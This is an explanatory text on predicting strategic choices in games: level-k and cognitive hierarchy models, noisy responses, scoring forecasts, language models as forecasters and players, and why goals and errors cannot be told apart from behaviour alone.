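A level-1 Row player assumes Column chooses by tossing a coin. She expects 180 cents from Top and 60 from Bottom, so she plays Top. A level-1 Column player assumes the same about Row and expects 60 cents from either action, so he tosses a coin. If every player is level-1, the forecast is therefore 100% Top and 50% Left. This is nearly perfect for Row but badly wrong for Column, whose players apparently anticipated Row's choice.

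Level-2 Column players do expect Top, so they play Right. If a third of the players were level 1 and two thirds were level 2, the model would forecast 100% Top and 17% Left, which is very close to the data. Higher levels don't improve the forecast. Row plays Top at levels 1 and 2, Bottom at levels 3 and 4, Top at levels 5 and 6, and so on, with Column switching one level after Row. The model never reaches the equilibrium mixture in this game, however many steps of reasoning the players take.

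One Row player in the experiment did choose Bottom, which a forecast of exactly 100% rules out. Modellers usually deal with this by giving each level some chance of error. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) describe a version with four parameters: the shares of level-1 and level-2 players, and an error rate for each. In that version, the chance of an error doesn't depend on how much the error reduces the player's payoff.

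It is also a little strange that a level-3 player should believe everybody else is at level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let her believe in all the lower levels at once. She knows their relative numbers but assumes that nobody thinks as far ahead as she does. Camerer and his co-authors defend this assumption with evidence that people overrate their own relative skill. They also need to say how common each level is, and for this they use a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level *k* is

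f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!.

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps. The ratio of level-*k* players to those one level below is τ/*k*, so high levels quickly become rare. This fits the idea that each extra step strains working memory more. A level-*k* player believes that the share of any lower level *h* is *f*(*h*) divided by the total share of all levels below *k*.

With τ at 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher still. A level-2 Column player assumes that 40% of Row players are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. He therefore expects Top with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1, or 80%. Right then pays him 72 cents on average and Left 48, so he plays Right, as does every Column player above him. Column players at levels 0 and 1 toss coins, so 28% of all Column players choose Left. That is well above one in eight, so every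 Row player from level 1 up chooses Top. The only Row players who choose Bottom are half of those at level 0, so the forecast for Top is 89%.

Camerer and his co-authors recommend 1.5 as an all-purpose value of τ, but their own estimates vary widely. Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, the median is 1.61. The estimate is 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for Nagel's German students, 3.0 for one group of Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. In one pair of experiments, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the same model to data from many other games and put τ between 0.51 and 0.59. In the matching game, a value of 0.55 predicts 71% Top and 45% Left, a much worse forecast than 1.5 gives.

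An analyst who chooses τ after seeing the results can set it to 2.3, which gives 95% Top and 17% Left, almost exactly what happened. With the same value, the model forecasts 5% Top and 83% Left for the version with the 44-cent prize, where Goeree and Holt observed 8% and 80%. This is a fair but easy test of the model, since the second version is close to a mirror image of the first.

When τ = 0, every player chooses each action with equal probability, but the forecast for Top doesn't rise steadily as τ increases. At τ = 3, only 10% of Column players choose Left, and Row players at level 5 and above notice that Bottom now pays more, so the forecast for Top drops to 79%. As τ grows large, the model approaches Nash equilibrium in games that players can solve by ruling out inferior actions in a finite number of rounds. Neither player has an inferior action to rule out in this game, and Camerer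 and his co-authors say the model doesn't approach equilibrium in every game.

### Combining noise with limited reasoning

Real players may well make careless mistakes and misjudge each other. Quantal level-k models allow for both by replacing the best response at each level with a logit response. In the version that Wright and Leyton-Brown test, level-0 players choose uniformly at random, and level-1 players respond to them with precision λ₁. Level-2 players respond with precision λ₂ to what they think level 1 does, and they may be wrong about how precise level 1 is. The model's five parameters are λ₁, λ₂, the precision that level-2 players attribute to level 1, and the shares of levels 1 and 2.

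Quantal cognitive hierarchy models make the same change to the model of Camerer, Ho and Chong. Each player makes a logit response to the mixture of levels below her. A simple form has two parameters, the average number of steps τ and a precision λ that everyone shares. If λ is 0, everyone chooses each action with equal probability, whatever τ is. As λ grows, the errors disappear and the model approaches the ordinary cognitive hierarchy model. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, start instead from a quantal response model. They let players differ in precision and underestimate the precision of others, and they show that cognitive hierarchy is a special case.

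With τ at 1.5 and λ at 0.05, the two-parameter model forecasts 88% Top and 37% Left.

| | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Observed by Goeree and Holt | 96% | 16% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| Level 1 only | 100% | 50% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 89% | 28% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5, λ = 0.05 | 88% | 37% |

The combined model does worse here than cognitive hierarchy alone. A level-2 Column player expects to gain only about 24 cents by choosing Right, and at this precision he fails to choose it nearly a quarter of the time. Row expects to gain 120 cents by choosing Top against a coin-tosser, so noise hardly affects her. An analyst would normally estimate both parameters from data. Since a high enough λ reduces the combined model to cognitive hierarchy, it can always fit the data used to estimate it at least as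 well. A better fit doesn't guarantee better predictions in new games, though Wright and Leyton-Brown found that quantal level-k did best across ten datasets.

With only 25 players in each role, the table is weak evidence for choosing between the models that come close. If the true probability of Left were 28%, there would still be about a 13% chance that four or fewer Column players chose it. But the 24 Row players who chose Top are strong evidence against Nash equilibrium, and the 4 Column players who chose Left are strong evidence against the idea that everybody is at level 1.

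### Caring about the other player's money

So far, the payoffs have been the cash prizes. But choosing Left against a Row player who picks Top costs Column 40 cents and gives Row an extra 280, and some people would think that a gift worth making. Camerer gives a simple formula for a player who cares about both prizes:

u₁(x₁, x₂) = v(x₁) + a·v(x₂).

Here x₁ is the player's own money, x₂ is the other player's, and *v* gives the value of an amount of money to whoever receives it. The weight *a* is positive for sympathy and negative for envy. At *a* = 0 the player is purely selfish. At *a* = 1 she values the other player's money as much as her own, and at *a* = −1 she cares only about the difference between the two.

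This formula changes only what players want, so an analyst still needs Nash equilibrium or one of the models above to predict how they choose. When *v* equals the amount of money, a little sympathy has a surprisingly large effect on the Nash equilibrium. If both players have a weight of 0.138, Row plays Top 96% of the time and Column plays Left 11% of the time. Column now minds playing Left less, so Row has to play Top much more often to keep him indifferent.

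That is about as close to the data as the best of the other models, but the forecast is very sensitive to the weight. Once the weight passes 1/7 (about 0.143), Column is happy to make the gift and always plays Left, so raising it from 0.138 to 0.15 moves the forecast for Left from 11% to 100%. The version with the 44-cent prize sets a lower limit on the weight. Row can give up 4 cents by playing Bottom against Left, which gives Column an extra 40, and she does so if her weight is above 0.1. The equilibrium is then Bottom and Left for certain, not far from the 92% and 80% observed. If she is selfish, the equilibrium goes back to 50% Top. To explain both results this way, nearly everyone's weight would have to be above 0.1 and few people's could be above 0.143. People surely differ more than that, so sympathy alone is an unlikely explanation, though it may contribute.

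Simpler settings provide better evidence that people care about others. When one player can divide a sum of money however she likes and the other has no say, she gives away 20% to 30% on average, according to Camerer. Even there, a fixed weight on the other player's payoff doesn't explain everything, because people also care how a division came about. They accept an uneven split more readily when it is chosen at random than when it is chosen by someone who profits from it. Camerer describes a model by the economist Matthew Rabin in which the weight is positive if the other player has been kind and negative if the other player has been mean. In this model, these feelings matter less as the sums grow.

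### What should Row do?

Suppose that Row cares only about her own money and has a good forecast of how people play this game. She should base her choice on the forecast for Column. If he plays Left more than one time in eight, she should play Top, and if less often, Bottom. The forecast for Row players doesn't help her choose, because it describes what people in her position do, including their mistakes.

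Against the Column players in the experiment, Top earned 84.8 cents on average and Bottom earned 73.6, and 24 of the 25 Row players chose Top. If one Column player had switched from Left to Right, only 12% would have chosen Left, and Bottom would have been slightly better. A level-1 Row player would still have picked Top, because she decides without considering what Column is likely to do. The model would have predicted her choice correctly, even though Bottom would have earned her slightly more on average.

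Using a noisy model's forecast as advice is also a mistake. A Row player who followed the quantal response forecast and played Top 82% of the time would have averaged 82.8 cents, 2 cents less than by always playing Top. Quantal response equilibrium makes sense only as a prediction, since nobody has a reason to choose the worse action on purpose.

An accurate forecast of Row's choice can even become bad advice for Row once Column learns it. If Column learns that 96% of Row players choose Top, his best response is to play Right every time. Row would then earn 40 cents by playing Top and 80 cents by playing Bottom.

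The models are still useful to Row when she applies them to Column. To measure how useful, Camerer and colleagues calculate how much more players in past experiments would have earned by responding optimally to a model's forecast. Across five sets of games, players using the cognitive hierarchy forecast would have made between 17% and 71% of the largest possible gain. With Nash equilibrium, they would have made at most 39%, and in one set they would have lost money.

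The advice depends on the parameters. In the matching game, cognitive hierarchy with τ at 2.3 predicts that Column will play Left 17% of the time, which makes Top the better choice for Row. With τ at 3, the prediction falls to 10% and Bottom is better. In Nash equilibrium, Column plays Left exactly one time in eight. Top, Bottom and every mixture of them then earn Row 75 cents on average, so she has no reason to prefer playing Top half the time. If she doesn't trust any of these forecasts, she can play Top one time in eight, which earns her 75 cents on average whatever Column does.

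## How accurately do these models predict behaviour?

In the matching game, the best advice for Row depended on whether people think an average of about 2.3 steps ahead or 3, and choices by fifty students in one game can't settle that. To find out which models to trust, researchers fit them to one set of choices and test them on another, usually across many games.

### Scoring a forecast

A good score should reward a model for giving high probability to what people did. The usual measure is the likelihood, which here is the probability that the forecast gave to all the observed choices together. Of Goeree and Holt's 25 Row players, 24 chose Top. A forecast of 50% Top gives those choices a likelihood of 0.5²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. The quantal response forecast of 82% Top gives them 0.82²⁴ × 0.18, which is about 52,000 times as much, and the cognitive hierarchy forecast of 89% gives them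 about 225,000 times as much. A forecast of 100% Top has a likelihood of zero, because one player chose Bottom. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum.

A cruder measure is how often people chose the action the model rated most likely. It is easier to understand, but it scores a 51% forecast the same as a 99% forecast.

Researchers usually keep fitting and scoring separate with tenfold cross-validation. They divide the data into ten parts, fit the model to nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. If they split up individual choices at random, the same games appear in both sets, so the score measures how well the model predicts more people playing the games it was fitted to. To measure how well it predicts new games, they have to hold out whole games. *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social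 Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games* describes a stricter test. The organisers published the results of 120 games and invited researchers to submit programs that would predict behaviour in 120 other games, played by other people.

These precautions make a difference. When Wright and Leyton-Brown ranked models on the data used for fitting and again on held-out data, a model had the same rank on both only 45% of the time. One model with eight parameters ranked fifth on the fitting data and fourteenth on the held-out data.

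### How much better could a model do?

An error rate is hard to interpret alone, because people playing the same game make different choices. If 60% of players choose one action, a rule that sees only the game can't correctly name a random player's choice more than 60% of the time. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model's improvement over a crude baseline with the largest improvement possible:

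completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best).

E_naive is the error from a method like random guessing, and E_best is the lowest error any rule could achieve with the same information. The estimate of E_best comes from a lookup table, which predicts that new players will make the most common recorded choice in each game. This only works when many people have played each game.

One test used 359 games with three actions per player, none strictly worse than another. Guessing was wrong 66% of the time, the cognitive hierarchy model 49% and the lookup table 41%. The model therefore reduced the error rate by 17 percentage points and the table by 25, which gives the model a completeness of 17/25, or 68%. In 175 games where one action was far better than the others against an opponent choosing at random, the model was wrong 28% of the time and the table 27%, for a completeness of 97%.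 The same model's completeness can thus vary widely with the games an experimenter chooses.

The test also did not measure most of what distinguishes this model from simpler ones. In every game in the data, the most likely action under the cognitive hierarchy model was the level-1 action, the best response to a random opponent, so the model would have scored the same without any deeper thinkers.

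High completeness can also come from flexibility, since a formula that could fit almost any behaviour will fit people's behaviour too. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends also judging a model by its restrictiveness, meaning how much conceivable behaviour it rules out. The usual calculation also gives each model its best-fitting parameters, which a forecaster facing a new population doesn't have. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead scores a theory using a probability distribution over its parameters, so that badly fitting values count against it. This could matter a lot for cognitive hierarchy, because estimates of its one parameter vary widely.

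For a forecaster with few observations, a more natural measure is the "equivalent number of observations", which is the number of people she would have to watch play a game for their average choice to predict everyone else's as well as the model does. In the competition's games, the first player either accepted a fixed payoff for each player or let the second player choose between two other pairs of payoffs. Among 116 students at Harvard, equilibrium predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with first players' choices and 0.98 with second players' choices. Their equivalent number of observations was 7.5 for second players but only 0.87 for first players, so watching one person would have predicted first players' choices slightly better than equilibrium theory did. The theory may have done worse for first players because they also have to forecast the second player's choice, whereas a selfish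 second player only has to compare two payoffs.

### Tests on many games

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published experiments, containing 142 games and 13,863 choices, and tested the models on whole games that had been left out of the fitting. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody took, so the theory's likelihood would have been zero. They therefore added some chance of random play and fitted its size to the data. In the best fit, random play made up well over half of the forecast. For games with several equilibria, they also tried using whichever one best matched the test data, which a real forecaster could not do. Even with that help, equilibrium predicted significantly worse than quantal level-k on six of the ten datasets and on the pooled data.

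Models with only noisy choice predicted better than models with only limited reasoning on some datasets and worse on others. Quantal level-k, which has both features, generally beat them. Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried 29 variations and recommended a simpler model, the two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy. It assigned the held-out choices about 10¹¹⁰ times the probability that random guessing did, compared with 10¹⁰⁹ times for the original five-parameter quantal level-k.

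On average, the simpler model gave each choice only about 1.2 times the probability that guessing did. The scores look more dramatic because each covers about a tenth of the data, or nearly 1,400 choices. The two models differ by about 0.3% per choice, so which one an analyst uses hardly matters in games like these, although the one with two parameters is easier to fit when data are scarce. Its best settings were an average of 1.12 steps and a precision of 0.20 with payoffs in cents, which imply that a third of people choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown think many people really may not reason strategically, but a large random group could also be making up for something the model lacks.

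Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, tried to predict only the most common action in each game. In 86 laboratory games with three actions per player, this was the level-1 action 72% of the time. A decision tree, a machine-learning method that sorts games by a series of yes-or-no questions, got 77% right. They then looked at the nine games that the tree got right and the level-1 rule got wrong. In one of them, the level-1 action paid 43, 91 or 11, depending on the opponent's move, an average of 48.3. More people chose an action that paid 47, 51 or 28, which averages only 42 but is safer. The other eight games had the same pattern. Based on this pattern, they added one parameter for risk aversion to the level-1 rule, which raised its accuracy to 79%, about the same as the tree's.

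Fudenberg and Liang next collected choices in 200 games with random payoffs. They also used an algorithm to find 200 games in which it predicted that people would depart from the improved level-1 rule.

| Share of games in which the prediction was right | Laboratory | Random | Designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nash equilibrium | 42% | 57% | 43% |
| Level 1 | 72% | 87% | 36% |
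| Level 1 with risk aversion | 79% | 92% | 38% |
| Decision tree | 77% | 86% | 67% |

The level-1 rule was right 92% of the time in one set of games but barely better than guessing in a set of designed games. The switch to online workers explains little of that drop, because the rule still got 68% right when online workers played the laboratory games. In the designed games, people often chose the action from the equilibrium that was best for both players. Predicting that action worked 65% of the time there but only 56% of the time across all the games. The best approach was a hybrid that used each game's features to choose between the two rules.

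Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They generated 2,416 games with two actions per player and had 4,900 people play 20 each without feedback, which produced 93,460 decisions. They left out games with only a mixed equilibrium, such as matching pennies. They then trained a neural network, with no theory of behaviour built in, to predict from a game's eight payoffs the share of people choosing each action.

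Zhu and colleagues scored models on a completeness scale where random choice is 0% and the neural network is 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, and a model combining level-1 reasoning, noisy choice and risk aversion scored 82%. True completeness could be lower, because a better predictor than the network may exist. The 18-point gap shows that people's choices contain regular patterns that the leading theories miss.

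To find those patterns, they kept the behavioural model's formulas but let a neural network set some of its parameters separately for each game. With everyone at level 2 and only the noise parameters varying, completeness rose to 96%. Also letting the level vary added only one point. The main fault of the standard models was therefore the assumption that people are equally error-prone in every game. Varying how well people responded to their own beliefs mattered more than varying how accurate they expected the other player to be, though both helped.

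Zhu and colleagues attribute this variation to complexity. They built an index from features such as the number of reasoning steps needed to find the equilibrium, the difficulty of the trade-off between the two actions, and the inequality of the payoffs. In a follow-up experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on the index. The correlations were 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for less than 6% of the variation in either measure. The index is therefore a rough measure of how hard a game is, though it seems right that people reason less well in harder games.

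### Forecasting games with no data

A language model can read the rules of a game with fifteen actions and a bonus for matching the other player, which a network trained on eight payoffs can't do. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, began with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. They prompted GPT-4o, now an old model, to reason to different depths, then found the mixture of prompts that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people.

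These agents were tested on two variants of the game before being used elsewhere. A comparison set of agents, each of which always picked one particular number, matched the original choices perfectly when mixed in the right proportions, but did worse on both variants than GPT-4o with no special instructions. Holding out some of the original players would not have exposed this failure, because those players were all playing the original game.

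Next, Manning and Horton varied the rules to define a family of 883,320 games. They drew 1,500 at random and assigned each of 4,500 people to one of them. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, with one to five people per game. Manning and Horton had built the agents months earlier and used these choices only to score the forecasts. Three people's choices are very little evidence of how others would play one game, but averaging over 1,490 randomly drawn games gives a fairly precise estimate of the agents' accuracy across the whole family.

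The theory-guided agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability, on average, as GPT-4o did without special instructions. They gave those choices 1.48 times as much probability as cognitive hierarchy with its parameter at 1.5, 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium, and 1.22 times as much as a forecast that gave every number the same probability. These averages are geometric means, so dividing one by another compares the alternatives with each other. The equal-probability forecast did better than the other three alternatives, and gave people's choices about 1.48/1.22, or 1.21, times as much probability as cognitive hierarchy did.

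The agents' largest margins were over forecasts that did worse than assigning every number equal probability, so their 22% gain over equal probabilities is a better measure of their accuracy. Cognitive hierarchy also had to use a parameter value from earlier studies, because there were no data from these games to fit. In games with roughly 5 to 20 numbers to choose from, 24% of people chose the number the agents considered most likely, and 53% chose one of the agents' top three. Predictions this accurate are useful for a game nobody has played before, but they leave a great deal of uncertainty.

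### When the player is a language model

Manning and Horton's agents stood in for people, but a forecaster may need to predict a language model that is itself the player, such as one that negotiates on somebody's behalf. The obvious shortcut is to reuse a model of human play.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers used records of 411 people playing 300 rounds each against simple computer opponents, and had four language models play the same opponents. They then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to find short programs that predicted each player's next move.

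The program found for people predicted every language model less accurately than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted people less accurately than the program for people did. Wang and colleagues refitted the numerical parameters each time, so the mismatch was in how the programs worked. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 tracked longer patterns.

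Suppose an opponent usually follows rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. It plays each move a third of the time, so counting its moves reveals nothing to exploit, but tracking which move follows which soon predicts most of them. The program for people could still learn such a pattern from which of its own moves had won in similar situations. This fits the win rates, since people found the simpler opponents' patterns more slowly than the three strongest language models did. The programs for those three models predicted one another well. The program for the fourth, GPT OSS 120B, predicted the others poorly, so a forecaster can't assume that one language model plays like another either.

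Formulas for human play fit language models better in one-shot games, though not always for reassuring reasons. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four openly available language models on all 144 two-by-two games that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. Fitting a quantal level-k model placed three of them near level 1, as it did people, and GPT OSS at about level 2.

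Yet in games with two equilibria, the three models whose average levels were similar to people's reached an equilibrium in only 17% to 33% of pairings, compared with about half for people and half for coin tosses. In the standards game, for example, two strict level-1 players would each pick their own favourite and always fail to match. A forecaster who relied on the similar average levels would have badly misjudged how often two of these models reach an equilibrium.

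Ferraz and colleagues also compared the model Qwen2.5 before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The two versions made nearly the same choices. But in the trained version only, the strength of an internal signal for the payoff incentive helped predict choices beyond what the payoffs themselves predicted. Two systems that have made similar choices in the past may therefore respond differently when the situation changes.

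Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen2.5 models on a ten-round game. In each round, four players each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor. People typically start by giving about half and then gradually give less. Models of every size tested kept their contributions flat or raised them, and they didn't cut back in the last round even when told it was the last. Changing settings such as how randomly the model picks its words partly reproduced the spread of human choices, but not the decline.

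These were fairly small, old models, and Teo cites a benchmark in which 25 language models did stop cooperating in the final round. Wang's and Ferraz's models are also at least a year old. The differences may not last, but the studies are good evidence against assuming that a model of people will work for an AI agent. A forecaster can start with a model of people as a hypothesis, but should check it against the system in question, with the same settings and the same kind of game.

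### From a population to one agent

All of these scores measure how well the models predict group behaviour. Zhu and colleagues modelled differences between games but not between people. Wang and colleagues describe average human play. Fudenberg and Liang's laboratory data didn't record which choices came from the same person.

A model can be nearly complete in this sense and still forecast individuals poorly. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a task outside game theory, in which 179 students said how much various lotteries were worth to them. A standard theory of choice under risk was 95% complete, but its predictions typically missed a student's answer by about 8 units of money. The lookup table missed by about the same amount, because students valued the same lottery differently. To do much better, a forecaster would need information about each student, such as her answers about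 other lotteries.

Accurate group forecasts also don't establish how much one person's move tells us about their next move. Suppose 70% of people choose A in some game and 30% choose B. Everyone might have a 70% chance of choosing A each time, or 70% of people might always choose A and the rest always choose B. If each person plays once, both explanations fit the data equally well. But if someone chooses B, the chance that they will choose B again is 30% under the first explanation and 100% under the second.

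## Can goals, beliefs and mistakes be told apart from observed moves?

A forecaster can know that somebody will choose the same action again without knowing why. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets £3, and if both defect, each gets £1. If only one defects, the defector gets £5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player £2 more if the other cooperates and £1 more if the other defects, so somebody who wants only money should defect. Suppose Clara plays once against a stranger and cooperates.

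Clara may care about the stranger. If she values a pound for him at more than two thirds of a pound for herself, cooperating is better whatever he does. Or she may want only money but misunderstand the rules. If she thinks the stranger will see her choice and copy it, she expects £3 from cooperating and £1 from defecting.

She may also want only money, understand the rules and cooperate through random error. Suppose she thinks the stranger is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so that defecting would earn her £1.50 more on average. If her choices follow a logit response with a precision of 0.5 per pound, she cooperates 32% of the time.

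Suppose a forecaster initially gives each explanation a probability of one third. After seeing Clara cooperate, the forecaster should give 43% to concern for the stranger, 43% to the misunderstanding and 14% to random error. If Clara then cooperates with ten strangers in a row, without learning what they chose, random error becomes very unlikely. But concern and misunderstanding remain equally probable, and no amount of data of this kind would distinguish them, which economists call an identification problem.

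The explanations lead to different forecasts once the situation changes. In the table, Clara values the stranger's money as much as her own if she cares about him, and her beliefs about him change only if someone corrects them.

| Why Clara cooperated | Chance she cooperates in the same game | After someone explains the rules again | With prizes four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about the stranger | 100% | 100% | 100% |
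| She thinks he will copy her | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| She makes random errors | 32% | 32% | 5% |

To tell concern from misunderstanding, an observer who can choose what to observe next could explain the rules to Clara and watch what she does. Someone who only wants to forecast her next choice in the same game doesn't need to, since the forecast is the same either way.

A friend who wants to help Clara does need to know why she chose as she did. If she cares about the stranger, she has already chosen well. If she misread the rules, the friend should explain them. If she is prone to slips, the friend should ask her to check her choice before submitting it.

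### Explanations that agree in every situation

Explaining the rules separates concern from misunderstanding, but some explanations agree about what a person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward into a strategy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and errors. If *R* is the reward and *p* the planner, the agent's strategy is

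π = p(R).

An observer who knows an agent's strategy π completely can forecast everything the agent will do and has nothing left to learn from watching. Even so, for every strategy π and every reward *R*, there is a planner *p* that turns *R* into π, because *p* can produce π whatever the reward is.

Suppose Clara cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma. At least three explanations fit her moves equally well. She may be rational and have a reward of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. She may be anti-rational, meaning that she always picks the action with the lowest reward, and have a reward of −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Or her reward may be 0 for everything, and she cooperates out of a habit unrelated to what she wants.

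The same trick works on any realistic account of a person. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If some mixture of goals and biases explains everything a person does, the opposite goals with the opposite planner explain it equally well.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which outcomes an agent prefers. If an observer knows that an agent is fully rational, she can narrow down its reward by watching it in enough different environments. But this doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the planner is unknown too.

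A helper's regret is how far the outcome falls short of the best one achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward that fits the agent's behaviour makes this regret at least half the worst possible regret.

For example, suppose someone buys a product only after seeing a manipulative advertisement. She may be rational and the advertisement may have changed what she wants, or it may have led her to act against what she still wants. A shop can forecast its sales using either account, but a friend deciding whether to hide the advertisements from her needs to know which one is correct.

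### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't favour the sensible explanation over the seemingly absurd one, an anti-rational Clara. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

Of all the pairs of a planner and a reward that together produce Clara's strategy, one has the shortest program. Adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, turns that program into one for the strategy itself. A few more lines turn the strategy into a planner that always produces it, paired with a reward of zero, and a few different lines produce the rational or the anti-rational Clara. Each of these odd explanations is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner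 and reward also takes only a few lines, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

Limiting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help much either. It excludes the three extreme Claras, but it probably allows others that divide the complexity arbitrarily between the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the odd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to define what counts as a bias, and judgments of that differ between cultures and even for the same person on different occasions.

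This part is open to doubt, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might already represent her goals and how she pursues them, and separating the two would then add little length. Even so, the sensible explanation would only be about as short as the odd ones, and its opposite would be about as short too.

The proofs also treat a few lines of code as negligible, but they could matter a great deal. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. Whether this favours the right explanation depends on the programming language, since a language can include an instruction to minimise as easily as one to maximise.

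### Assumptions that would help

People often judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One is that people usually choose better actions more often than worse ones, which rules out the anti-rational Clara. Another is that people rarely want to be ill or poor for its own sake.

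A weak assumption may not rule out enough explanations, while a strong one can be wrong. An analyst who assumes that all of a person's errors are random will interpret a systematic mistake as a preference. For example, someone who wants a pension but repeatedly fails to save for it will seem not to want one.

Information about *how* an agent decides can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. Alice may want the money and judge Bob's hand by the odds, in which case she believes she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge his hand by his confidence, in which case she believes she will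 probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling is rational in either case, given what she believes.

If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when the chance of winning is above or below a half. But the analyst would need to know what the program's variables represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" may track something else, and human brains have no labelled variables.

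### Errors that can explain anything

When economists fit models to experiments, they usually know the players' goals and must infer their errors. In quantal response equilibrium, these errors come from random disturbances to the payoffs. Haile and colleagues show that, without strong limits on the disturbances, the model fits any behaviour in a single game, provided every action has some chance of being chosen.

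Their construction is easy to reproduce in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that both players want only money and yet each cooperates 90% of the time. Against such an opponent, defecting is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = £1.90 more than cooperating. Let the disturbance to cooperating be +£2 nine times in ten and −£18 the tenth time, with no disturbance to defecting. Each disturbance averages zero, as the model requires, and each player cooperates exactly when the £2 arrives. So 90% cooperation is a quantal response equilibrium between selfish players. (The formal model needs smooth distributions, but an analyst can spread these values out slightly and get the same result.)

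Here the disturbances to the two actions are independent but have different distributions. Haile and colleagues prove that the model can also fit anything if the disturbances have the same distribution but may depend on each other. Researchers usually assume that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, most often using the logit formula, under which a selfish player never cooperates more than half the time. What such a model rules out therefore depends largely on the choice of formula.

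A disturbance that favours cooperating nine times in ten closely resembles a preference for cooperating, and some interpretations of the model treat it as one. If the model can fit any choices whatever the payoffs are, then choices in one game provide no information about unknown payoffs.

Haile and colleagues discuss several restrictions that make the model testable again. One is that players must choose better actions more often than worse ones. The 90% cooperators violate this if they want only money, so an analyst who accepts the restriction can't assume both that they are selfish and that they are in this kind of equilibrium.

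Another restriction is that the disturbances stay the same when the payoffs change. Suppose an organiser pays every defector an extra £1.50. Defecting is now worth at least £2.50 more than cooperating, so a £2 disturbance is never enough to make someone cooperate, and cooperation should fall from 90% to zero. If it only falls to 70%, the explanation is wrong, and the restriction prevents an analyst from inventing new disturbances to fit the 70%.

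A weaker restriction applies to games in which an analyst can remove one of a player's actions without changing how the other players respond to the remaining actions, such as some games where that player moves first. If the disturbances to the remaining actions stay the same, the removal should never make any of those actions less likely.

Each restriction could be false. For example, larger prizes might bring larger disturbances, and then a test would fail because of the restriction rather than because of quantal response equilibrium. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, instead replaces the single forecast with a set of possible choice probabilities that doesn't depend on a particular error formula.

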